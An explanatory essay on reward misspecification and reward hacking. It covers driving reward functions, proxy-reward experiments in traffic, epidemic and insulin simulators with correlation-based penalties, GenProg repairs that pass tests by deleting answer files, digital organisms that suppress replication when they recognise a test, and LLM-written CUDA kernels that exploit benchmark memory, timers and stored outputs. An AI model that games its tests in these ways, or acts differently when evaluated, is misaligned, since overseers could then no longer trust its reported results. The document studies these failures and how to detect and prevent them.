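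Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a function whose best policy was wrong for the task in at least some layouts. 83% of the functions worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only an easy layout would not have noticed the problem.

One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of the four states looks sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away. Even if the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way there, it earns about $9 \times 0.3$ going out, 10 while eating and −9 coming back, which is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Staying at the water earns up to 0.3 per step. Most participants (83%) judged how good each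 state was by itself, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

The tuning also fitted the reward to the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 reward functions under different settings of one algorithm. The functions' rankings under different settings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. Among 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had discarded a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms, which is a lenient test. The study covers only one toy task, but real driving rewards have more terms to get wrong.

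### A reward for learning in simulation

The reward designers could reply that they wrote the rewards to help an agent learn in a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody, and never meant them to measure how bad a real crash is. They also have a practical reason to keep the penalty small. An untrained agent crashes on most trips, so if it loses 1.1 million points for a crash and earns 100 for a safe trip, its best option is to stay parked, and it may never learn to drive.

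Knox and colleagues suggest that a designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. Both remedies require the designer to specify the penalty's true value.

The defence is right that a low penalty in a simulator is not reckless. But if the reward is only a teaching aid, readers need a separate statement of the aim. Though many of the papers reported other measures of performance, when a trained car crashes often, readers can't tell from those measures alone whether it learned badly or learned exactly what the reward function encouraged.

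Later evidence supports part of the defence. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) give an agent up to 100 points for completing its route. A crash ends the trial and deducts 1 point, a penalty they keep small so that an untrained agent isn't discouraged from driving. A crash halfway therefore earns about 49 points and a parked car earns none, which fails the ordering check. Yet their agent scored 64 on a CARLA benchmark, against 22 for Roach, a popular earlier system, and hit other vehicles about a seventh as often. Losing the points for the rest of the route was apparently enough to teach the agent to avoid many collisions, but it doesn't teach the agent when to stay parked.

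### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Roach's reward sums terms for speed, position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues found that it sometimes taught the car to wait at green lights. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car collects the full speed reward, and lights in the CARLA simulator are red most of the time. How well the reward worked also depended heavily on the training settings. When they quadrupled the amount of experience used in each update, the score with Roach's reward fell from 34 to 2, while the score with their simpler reward rose from 21 to 38.

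Reward functions for self-driving cars are still commonly sums of separate terms. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines terms for progress and speed, a penalty for leaving the lane centre and a fixed penalty for crashing. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), combining lane-centre and safety rewards can leave a car following slow traffic indefinitely. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls poorly shaped rewards a pervasive limitation and notes that researchers test only a few handwritten variants.

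Multiplying by zero after a crash fixes the ordering but not the tolerance of risk. The PDM score, a metric from the NAVSIM driving benchmark, does this. As *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) sets out, it is

$$M = s_{\text{collision}}\; s_{\text{road}}\; \frac{5\,s_{\text{progress}} + 5\,s_{\text{time to collision}} + 2\,s_{\text{comfort}}}{12},$$

where each component runs from 0 to 1. A crash that is the car's fault can score 0, a stationary but otherwise perfect plan scores 7/12, and a perfect plan scores 1. The indifference point is $1 - 7/12 = 5/12$, or a crash in 42% of scenes. If a perfect plan covers 50 metres, that is one every 95 metres. Because a crash can't score below zero, a limit of one crash in 10,000 scenes would require giving the stationary car 0.9999.

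This matters more for training than for grading finished plans, and researchers now use the score for both. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a model to predict the PDM score and uses the predictions as a reward, which raised one system's driving score from 40.2 to 51.4. A model that predicts the PDM score accurately will also reproduce the score's tolerance of crashes.

Other researchers rank the aims by importance. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) organises them in a hierarchy in response to the failures that Knox's team identified. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) keeps them separate during learning and objects that even rewards written by language models combine everything into one number. But if safety always comes first, staying parked is better than driving whenever driving carries any risk of a crash, so the designer still has to decide how much risk to ignore.

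Automation can also repeat the old trial-and-error process faster. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), for example, AI agents write the reward code, and the system evaluates it by how often the trained car succeeds. This can miss the same faults if parking is never the right choice in the test scenarios.

A different approach measures agreement with human judgements before training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) presents the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of pairs of recordings with the reward function's. Without ties, it equals

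$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which they agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. The groups had only six and five people, and even those who saw it adjusted the weights 44 times on average. The coefficient also treats every disagreement alike. With 15 pairs and one error it is 0.87, whether the error concerns a slightly rough landing or a fatal crash.

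Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, try to replace the tuning entirely. In their method, the designer asks why each aim matters until reaching the fundamental ones, chooses something measurable for each, and sets the weights by asking people to compare hypothetical outcomes. Each answer rules out part of the remaining range of weights, so the answers never contradict one another. But the comparisons can only set weights for the quantities the designer chose to measure. In their driving example, peak acceleration or jerk stands in for collisions, and a car moving at walking pace may knock over a pedestrian with little of either.

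## Traffic, epidemic and insulin control: measuring the gap

Knox and colleagues could calculate that a driving reward ranks a crash above a parked car. They could not calculate how much worse a car trained on that reward would drive, because nobody has a formula for good driving. In a simulator, researchers can write two formulas. They train the agent on one, the metric, and hold back the other, usually called the "true reward", to stand in for the intended value. They can then measure both the baseline loss and the gap.

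Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did this with nine metrics in four simulators. In the traffic simulator, the agent controls a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, either where an on-ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In the epidemic simulator, which uses population data from Austin, Texas, the agent sees test results each day and raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing. In the glucose simulator, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth simulator is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

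The metrics have three kinds of flaw. A misweighted metric includes the right aims but gives them the wrong weights. A metric with an ontological error uses the wrong quantity to capture an aim, such as average speed instead of commute time. A metric with a scope error measures the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and congestion moves to the side streets.

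| Simulator | Flaw in the metric | Kind | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
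| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No |
| Epidemic | Leaves out political cost | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

### More capable agents and sudden drops

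For each metric, Pan and colleagues trained policies with neural networks of different sizes, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. In five of the nine cases, larger networks tended to score higher on the metric and lower on the true reward.

They also varied optimisation pressure in other ways. In Riverraid, the true reward first rose with the misweighted metric, then fell as training continued, although the same metric had done no harm as networks grew. Finer control over a car's acceleration left the traffic metric roughly constant but lowered the true reward. More testing in the epidemic simulator gave the agent better information but slightly lowered the true reward.

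In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the network reached a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions. In the highway merging task, small networks merged the self-driving car by slowing the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp permanently. A designer who had tested only small networks and extrapolated the trend would have had no warning of the drop.

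The sudden drop in the epidemic simulator is more debatable. The larger network imposed restrictions much earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It lost true reward because strict rules are unpopular when few people seem to be ill. Someone who thinks early action is worth the unpopularity would prefer the larger network's policy.

How to judge the glucose result also depends on whose aims count. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. Many patients would pay extra for lower risk, but Pan and colleagues were considering a patient who can't afford to.

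Not every flaw in a metric caused harm. One Riverraid metric rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

The true reward is usually unavailable outside such experiments, so Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without it. They took a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable behaviour, and measured how differently it would act from each tested policy in the situations that the tested policy reached. Each detector was scored on how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Each of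 the main detectors scored below 60% on at least one task, though some reached nearly 90% on others. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

### Blocking the on-ramp

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reused the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators and gave each one a base policy, an ordinary way of doing the task before any optimisation. The traffic policy imitates a standard model of human driving, the epidemic policy imitates a mixture of handwritten strategies and strategies that governments actually used, and the glucose policy imitates a conventional insulin controller.

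The traffic metric is the average speed of all cars, and the true reward is based on commute time. Suppose that ten cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp, with a self-driving car in front. If the two merge, everyone drives at 20 m/s. If the self-driving car stops, it also blocks the car behind it, and the ten on the highway speed up to 25 m/s. The average speed is then

$$\frac{10 \times 25 + 2 \times 0}{12} \approx 20.8\ \text{m/s}.$$

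The metric improves by 4%, but two of the twelve cars never finish their commutes. In general, with $n$ cars on the highway and $m$ on the ramp, blocking the ramp raises the average speed whenever it speeds up highway traffic by more than a fraction $m/n$, which is 20% in this example.

The epidemic metric again leaves out political cost. For glucose, Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the earlier roles, making the cost of insulin the metric and the patient's health the true reward. Researchers choose which formula counts as the true reward, and how meaningful the measured losses are depends on that choice.

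The table shows each policy's true reward (the median of five training runs) and the two losses calculated from it. Traffic and glucose values are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| After training on the metric alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| After training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |
| Baseline loss | 55.10 | 17.31 | 526.4 |
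| Gap | 56.45 | 26.92 | 555.6 |

In all three simulators, keeping the base policy would have been better than training on the metric. Training on the true reward improved traffic by 1.35, while training on the metric made it worse by 55.10, about 41 times as much. The loss was about 18 times the gain for glucose and about 1.8 times the gain for the epidemic. The gaps are estimates, because a policy trained on the true reward may not be the best possible one.

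### Correlation under a base policy

All three metrics had looked reasonable. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, designers usually imagine an ordinary range of behaviour and choose a metric that works within it. They formalise this by defining a proxy with the base policy's behaviour as the reference distribution.

The definition needs the occupancy measure, which is the share of its time that a policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with early steps counting for more:

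$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The shares add up to 1. Let $R(s,a)$ be the true reward and $\tilde R(s,a)$ the metric's reward for one step. A policy's average true reward and average metric are then

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a), \qquad M(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\tilde R(s,a).$$

Let $\pi_0$ be the base policy, and let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards over the states and actions it visits. The metric is an $r$-correlated proxy if

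$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R - M(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R - V(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0.$$

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated over the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy, $V(\pi) < V(\pi_0)$, which means the baseline loss is positive.

The definition excludes metrics that were poor from the start, such as the negative of the true reward. It still allows a metric to be badly wrong about behaviour that is rare or absent under the base policy. In all their test environments, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the metric correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy, but that this correlation broke down once they optimised the metric.

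The correlation between a metric and the true reward depends on whose behaviour one measures. Pan and colleagues had compared total rewards over 30 runs of policies they were training. In most cases the correlation was positive even when reward hacking occurred, but it was negative when average speed replaced commute time at the merge. Laidlaw and colleagues looked at individual moments of human-like driving and found a positive correlation, because higher average speed went with shorter commutes.

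### A guaranteed improvement

Staying close to the base policy's behaviour should help to preserve the correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{V(\pi) - V(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{M(\pi) - M(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The left side is the true improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations. The first term in the brackets is the improvement in the metric, also in standard deviations, which the designer can observe. The second is a penalty for departing from the base policy. It grows with the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures,

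$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\bigl(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)\bigr)^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}.$$

Dividing by $\mu_{\pi_0}$ means that the same increase in a behaviour's frequency adds more to the divergence if the base policy rarely does it. A rise from 20% of the time to 30% adds $0.1^2/0.2 = 0.05$, while a rise from 0.1% to 10.1% adds $0.1^2/0.001 = 10$.

The factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ measures how much of the metric's variation is unrelated to the true reward. It is 0 for a perfect correlation and close to 1 for a weak one. The metric's improvement can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, so the guaranteed gain is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}\,(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$. Despite the factor $1/r$, this limit is lower for weaker correlations. It is $0.5\sqrt{\chi^2}$ for $r = 0.8$ and $0.15\sqrt{\chi^2}$ for $r = 0.3$.

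The proof takes a few lines. Let $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ be the true reward and the metric after rescaling, so that both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and let $D = \tilde Z - rZ$. Under the base policy, $D$ has mean 0 and variance $1 + r^2 - 2r^2 = 1 - r^2$. Under the new policy, its mean is the metric's gain minus $r$ times the true gain. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this mean satisfies

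$$\sum_{s,a}(\mu_\pi - \mu_{\pi_0})\,D \;\le\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

Solving for the true gain gives the bound.

As an example, take $r = 0.8$ and a policy that improves the metric by 1.5 standard deviations. Then $\sqrt{1-r^2} = 0.6$. If the divergence is 4, the true reward rises by at least

$$\frac{1.5 - 0.6 \times 2}{0.8} = 0.375$$

standard deviations. If the divergence is 9, the bound is $(1.5 - 0.6 \times 3)/0.8 = -0.375$, which guarantees no improvement at all, though it still limits the baseline loss to 0.375 standard deviations. The two cases meet at a divergence of 6.25, where the bound is zero.

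If the new policy does something that the base policy never does, the bound does not apply. The formula for $\chi^2$ would divide by zero, and the correlation carries no information about such behaviour. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a policy that always does so has a divergence that is either enormous or impossible to calculate.

The bound also applies to the earlier delivery robot example if choosing a robot counts as a single action and the base policy chooses one at random. There are 501 robots, 100 each of types A to E and one F, which drives in circles. Under this policy, the correlation between metres and parcels is about 0.97. Always sending a type E robot raises the metric by 1.39 standard deviations at a divergence of 4.01. The bound guarantees at least 1.3 extra parcels, and the actual gain is 2.0. Always sending F raises the metric by 3.49 standard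 deviations, but at a divergence of 500. The bound then allows a loss of up to 3.03 parcels, and the actual loss is 2.99. Maximising the bound therefore selects type E rather than F, the robot that drives the most metres.

The bound limits the baseline loss, but it limits the gap only if the designer also knows that the base policy is nearly optimal. It can also block real progress. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which the bound is not positive for any policy, even though some policy beats the base policy on both the metric and the true reward using only behaviour that the base policy already shows.

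### Why small changes to single actions are not enough

The bound leads to a training method. Instead of maximising the metric alone, the designer maximises

$$M(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

A simpler, more common method compares the two policies' action probabilities in each situation and penalises the difference. For a language model that gives one answer to one prompt, the two approaches are equivalent, because the answer doesn't lead to any later situation. In longer tasks, small changes can add up. For example, an insulin controller makes 288 decisions a day. If it gives slightly less insulin each time to save money, each decision looks normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

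A small change in an agent's action probabilities can greatly change how much time it spends in each state, as a simplified version of an example by Laidlaw and colleagues shows. An agent nearly always starts in a good state, and one of its actions moves it permanently to a bad one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a base policy that takes this action 1% of the time spends about half of its discounted time in the good state, while a policy that takes it 2% of the time spends about a third there. If $\gamma$ moves closer to 1 and the two probabilities shrink in proportion, the difference between them can be made arbitrarily small, but the good state's share still falls from about a half to about a third.

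If the bad state scores higher on the metric, a penalty on single decisions may therefore be too weak to keep a policy from moving there. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any such penalty, at any strength, there is a task with an $r$-correlated proxy in which some policy improves the penalised metric but lowers the true reward. This may also help explain the weak results of Pan and colleagues' detectors, which compared policies one action at a time.

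Penalising the divergence between occupancy measures is harder, because nobody can calculate it exactly in a large simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. This network estimates $\log(\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_0})$, which the algorithm uses to calculate a penalty that it subtracts from the reward at each step.

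The next table shows the true reward for each method at its best penalty strength, with traffic and glucose again in thousands. KL divergence, the usual choice for language models, grows only with the logarithm of how much more often the new policy does something than the old one, while chi-squared divergence grows in proportion to that ratio.

| What the penalty compares | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose |
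| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Single actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Time in each state, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 |
| Time in each state and action, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| No change (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |

Every penalty prevented the disaster, but penalties on single actions barely improved on the base policy in the epidemic and glucose simulators. The penalty on states and actions together achieved 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic simulator and 86% in the glucose simulator. In the epidemic simulator it achieved only 11%, and the penalty on states alone achieved 16%. The epidemic metric omits political cost, which may be why less improvement was possible there.

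These results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to find the best penalty strength. The choice mattered a great deal in traffic, where the penalty on states and actions gave −1.15 with $\lambda = 0.00004$ but −54.35 with a quarter of that strength, nearly as bad as no penalty.

### Preparing for the worst true reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from the same definition but treats the true reward as an opponent's choice. The opponent picks the reward function that is worst for a given policy, from all those that have correlation $r$ with the metric under the base policy. The designer looks for the policy that does best against this opponent.

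The worst case has an exact formula. If $g$ is the metric's improvement in standard deviations, the true improvement is at least

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

standard deviations. For the earlier example, with $r = 0.8$ and $g = 1.5$, this gives 0.41 at a divergence of 4 and −0.36 at a divergence of 9, compared with 0.375 and −0.375 before. Both formulas cross zero at the same divergence, 6.25, so the new one does not certify any additional policy as an improvement. But it ranks policies by their exact worst case, which can change the one that training selects. For the delivery robots, it puts the largest possible loss from choosing F at 2.99 parcels, exactly the real loss.

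The opponent can make a state arbitrarily bad if the base policy never visits it, so a robust policy should avoid such states. Liu and colleagues found that policies from Laidlaw's method still visited some of them. They attributed this to the second neural network, which had received too little training to recognise these states. Training it for longer reduced the problem. In the glucose and epidemic simulators, however, the network identified no such states for any policy, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed them.

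They repeated the experiments with their own base policies, whose scores differ from those above. On the true reward, with traffic in its original units and glucose in thousands, the results were mixed:

| | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' method | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 |
| Robust method | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 |

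The robust policies did much better in the worst case than the older method. In traffic, the estimated worst-case score was −268 standard deviations, compared with about −51,000 for the older method at the same assumed correlation. The base policy scores zero on this scale by definition, and the robust policies scored below zero in all three simulators (−268, −63 and −1.7). None of them was therefore guaranteed to beat the base policy, although all three did on the true reward. An exact optimiser would never have scored below zero, because it could have copied the base policy.

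A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. This assumption rules out many far-fetched reward functions, and the true reward rose to −675 in traffic and −9.90 in the epidemic. The designer can also see which weights would hurt the policy most and revise the metric. The advantage shrank when the true reward included features that were missing from the metric, and a designer who left political cost out of the metric could easily leave it out of the list of features too.

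### Finding $r$ without the true reward

Both methods need a value for $r$, which compares the metric with the true reward. This is a serious objection to them, because a designer who could calculate the true reward everywhere would optimise it directly. Any other designer has to estimate $r$, and a wrong estimate can make the guarantee false. In the example with a divergence of 4, a designer who believes that $r$ is 0.8 expects a gain of at least 0.375 standard deviations. If $r$ is really 0.5, the bound is −0.46, which allows a loss.

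A designer who doesn't know the real $r$ can assume a low value. If it is below the real one, the penalty is stronger than necessary, and a policy that maximises the penalised metric still can't do worse than the base policy. In the extreme case, $r = 0$, the designer can calculate $\lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}$ from the metric alone. But the metric's gain never exceeds $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, so no policy then beats the base policy on the penalised metric. The designer has to assume some correlation to be sure of any gain.

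Guessing low has not been safe in practice either. At the extreme setting, Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty on states and actions gave a glucose score of −113.3, worse than the base policy's −72.6. Liu and colleagues trained robust policies for nine values of $r$ in each of four simulators, including a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. Only 13 of the 36 settings beat the base policy on the true reward. In glucose, assuming $r = 0.1$ gave −169.3, worse than the base policy's −79.7. Errors in estimating the divergence, or incomplete training, seem more likely causes of such results than the excessive caution Liu and colleagues suggest, because a cautious policy would stay close to the base policy and score about the same.

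Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, around 0.3 or 0.4, if nothing is known about $r$. This worked well in traffic and the tomato world, but in glucose control the best true reward came at 0.8, and values up to 0.6 did worse than the base policy. They also propose, but have not tested, a method that avoids choosing a single value. The designer would calculate how far each policy falls short of the best worst-case score at each possible $r$, then pick the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

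A more direct approach is to estimate $r$ from a sample of the base policy's states and actions, which people could score by hand without a formula. With 100 independent judgements and a sample correlation of 0.8, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. Using the lower end reduces the guaranteed gain in the example from 0.375 to about 0.15. Successive moments of one drive are not independent, so a real sample would have to be larger.

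If the designer learns the metric from such judgements, its error also gives an estimate of the correlation $r$. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, then $r$ is at least $1 - \varepsilon$. For example, an error of 20% of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8.

Sampling works badly for rare loopholes, though. A random sample of 100 of the 501 delivery robots misses F about four times in five. When it does, the correlation in the sample is exactly 1, and the confidence interval shrinks to a single point. The penalty then disappears, so maximising the penalised metric selects F again.

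## Programs evolved against an automatic check

Software tests are a convenient metric for evolving programs because a computer can run them quickly and without human help. But they cover only a few of the inputs that a program might receive, so they can miss faults that occur only on rare inputs.

GenProg, which Westley Weimer and colleagues published in 2009, evolves repairs for bugs. The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, including at least one that exposes the bug. GenProg deletes, copies and reorders pieces of the program's own code, and variants that pass more tests leave more offspring. The search succeeds when a variant passes every test.

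### Useless repairs that passed

Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, lists several repairs that earned full marks without fixing the program.

| Program | What the check measured | What it assumed | What GenProg produced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web server with a security hole | Answers to five requests, such as one for the home page | The repair would leave other functions alone | A server that no longer accepts data from users |
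| Sorting program | Whether the output is in order | The output contains the input numbers | A program that returns an empty list |
| Programs with stored answers | Whether the output matches a file of correct answers | The file stays where it is | A program that deletes the file and outputs nothing |
| Programs with a processor limit | Processor time used | A program that isn't computing has finished | Programs that sleep forever |
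| PHP, a programming language | A status code passed between two pieces of test software | Both pieces decode it in the same way | A program that always crashes |

The sorting tests came from researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, so an empty list passed because it had no numbers to be out of order. A complete test would also check that the output contains exactly the numbers in the input.

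Deleting the answer file did more damage because it also gave the other variants perfect scores, so the scores no longer distinguished repaired programs from broken ones. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers found the cause by inspecting the programs.

Weimer suggests checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. This takes as little effort as calculating a statue's score before evolving walkers, and it would have caught most of the cases in the table. It would not have prevented the web server from losing a function, where GenProg needed a sixth test to produce a good repair.

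More tests help, but no finite set is enough, because a program could store the right answer to each tested input in a table and return nonsense for everything else. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, a retrospective by GenProg's creators, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) make the general point that some program always satisfies a partial specification without doing the full job. Researchers now also check repairs with tests that were not used in the search, run them on random inputs and compare them with the developer's own fix.

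Le Goues and colleagues think the last comparison is too strict. One GenProg repair limited a directory server to request codes up to 127. The developers' fix set no such limit, but the server has only 30 request codes. In another experiment, a repair closed a security hole in PHP but disabled the replacement of single characters. They replayed 12,000 past requests, and the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. Losing a function can therefore have little effect on users, though the web server's five tests could not have shown this.

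### Digital organisms that stopped replicating

Charles Ofria ran into a harder version of the problem with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for space in a computer. Organisms that perform certain computing tasks get to run their code faster, so they replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with frequent mutations without their also evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

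Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they recognised those inputs. The check relied on organisms replicating at the same rate in the test as outside it.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the ordinary ones. This helped, but rates kept rising, because some organisms now performed the tasks only part of the time. Suppose that ordinary organisms double in number every day and organisms that perform a task quadruple. A mutant that performs the task half of the time then multiplies by an average of 3 a day. Of 100 such mutants, about 50 perform the task during the test and die, and the other 50 pass. If their exact copies face no further tests, there are

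$$50 \times 3^n$$

of them after $n$ days, compared with $100 \times 2^n$ descendants of 100 ordinary organisms. The mutants are behind after one day, by 150 to 200, but ahead after two, by 450 to 400. After five days they lead by 12,150 to 3,200. The test halves their number once, while the faster replication continues.

Repeating the test would have made this harder but would not have prevented it. An organism that performs the task with probability $q$ passes $k$ independent tests with probability $(1-q)^k$. Ten tests would let through only one in 1,024 organisms that perform the task half the time, but about 35% of those that perform it a tenth of the time.

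The fix that worked tracked replication rates along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. An organism gained nothing by behaving differently in a test, because its replication counted wherever it happened. Comparing each organism with all its ancestors, not just its parent, probably also stopped small increases from adding up over generations.

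### Faster code for graphics processors

In newer systems, a language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes new versions of them. This takes far fewer attempts than random mutation, but the selection step is the same.

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses such a search to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2025). In the company's report, Lange and co-workers called their archive of results a "Verified CUDA Kernel Dataset".

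A Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that they were bogus. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). In a number of cases, the exploit let kernels avoid the correctness check.

*Kevin* (2025), a paper on another kernel-writing system, describes how such a fault arises in KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that Sakana AI also used:

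1. The test runs the reference program, which writes the correct answer into a block of memory.
2. The test runs the candidate, which receives the same block for its own output.
3. The candidate computes only part of the answer, and the rest of the block still holds the correct values.
4. The test compares the two outputs and finds no difference.

A kernel that computes only 1% of the output might run nearly 100 times faster and still pass if memory already holds the correct answer for the rest. *Kevin* fixes this by running the candidate first, before any correct answer is in memory.

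Later that year, Sakana AI's researchers ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and reported the results in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with known flaws. Some kernels had shown fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

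Some of the flawed tasks had outputs so small that rounding errors could exceed them. If a test accepts any error below 0.01 and every correct value is below 0.01, a kernel can pass by returning zeros. KernelBench also tested each kernel on inputs of a single size, so a kernel that passed could still fail on other sizes. Lange and colleagues' replacement benchmark varies the inputs and starting values and measures running time in several ways. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes specifying which input sizes a kernel must handle and testing it on sizes its developer hasn't seen, but acknowledges that this doesn't eliminate reward hacking.

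The timer can be faulty too. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports an 18-fold speed-up that was entirely artificial, because the kernel had moved its work to extra queues on the processor and so distorted the timing. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer kernel benchmark, rejected 589 agent submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for exploits. The four most common were:

| Exploit | Submissions | How it raises the score |
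| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower precision | 259 | Computes with shorter, less exact numbers and converts the result back |
| Replaced timer | 134 | Overrides the timing functions so that they report short times |
| Hidden work | 100 | Uses queues that the timer does not record |
| Stored output | 67 | Saves the answer from the correctness check and returns it during timing |

These are only the exploits that the benchmark's checks detected, so the true share may be higher. The most common one, giving up a little precision for speed, is also the most defensible because some users would want that trade, but the task had specified the precision.

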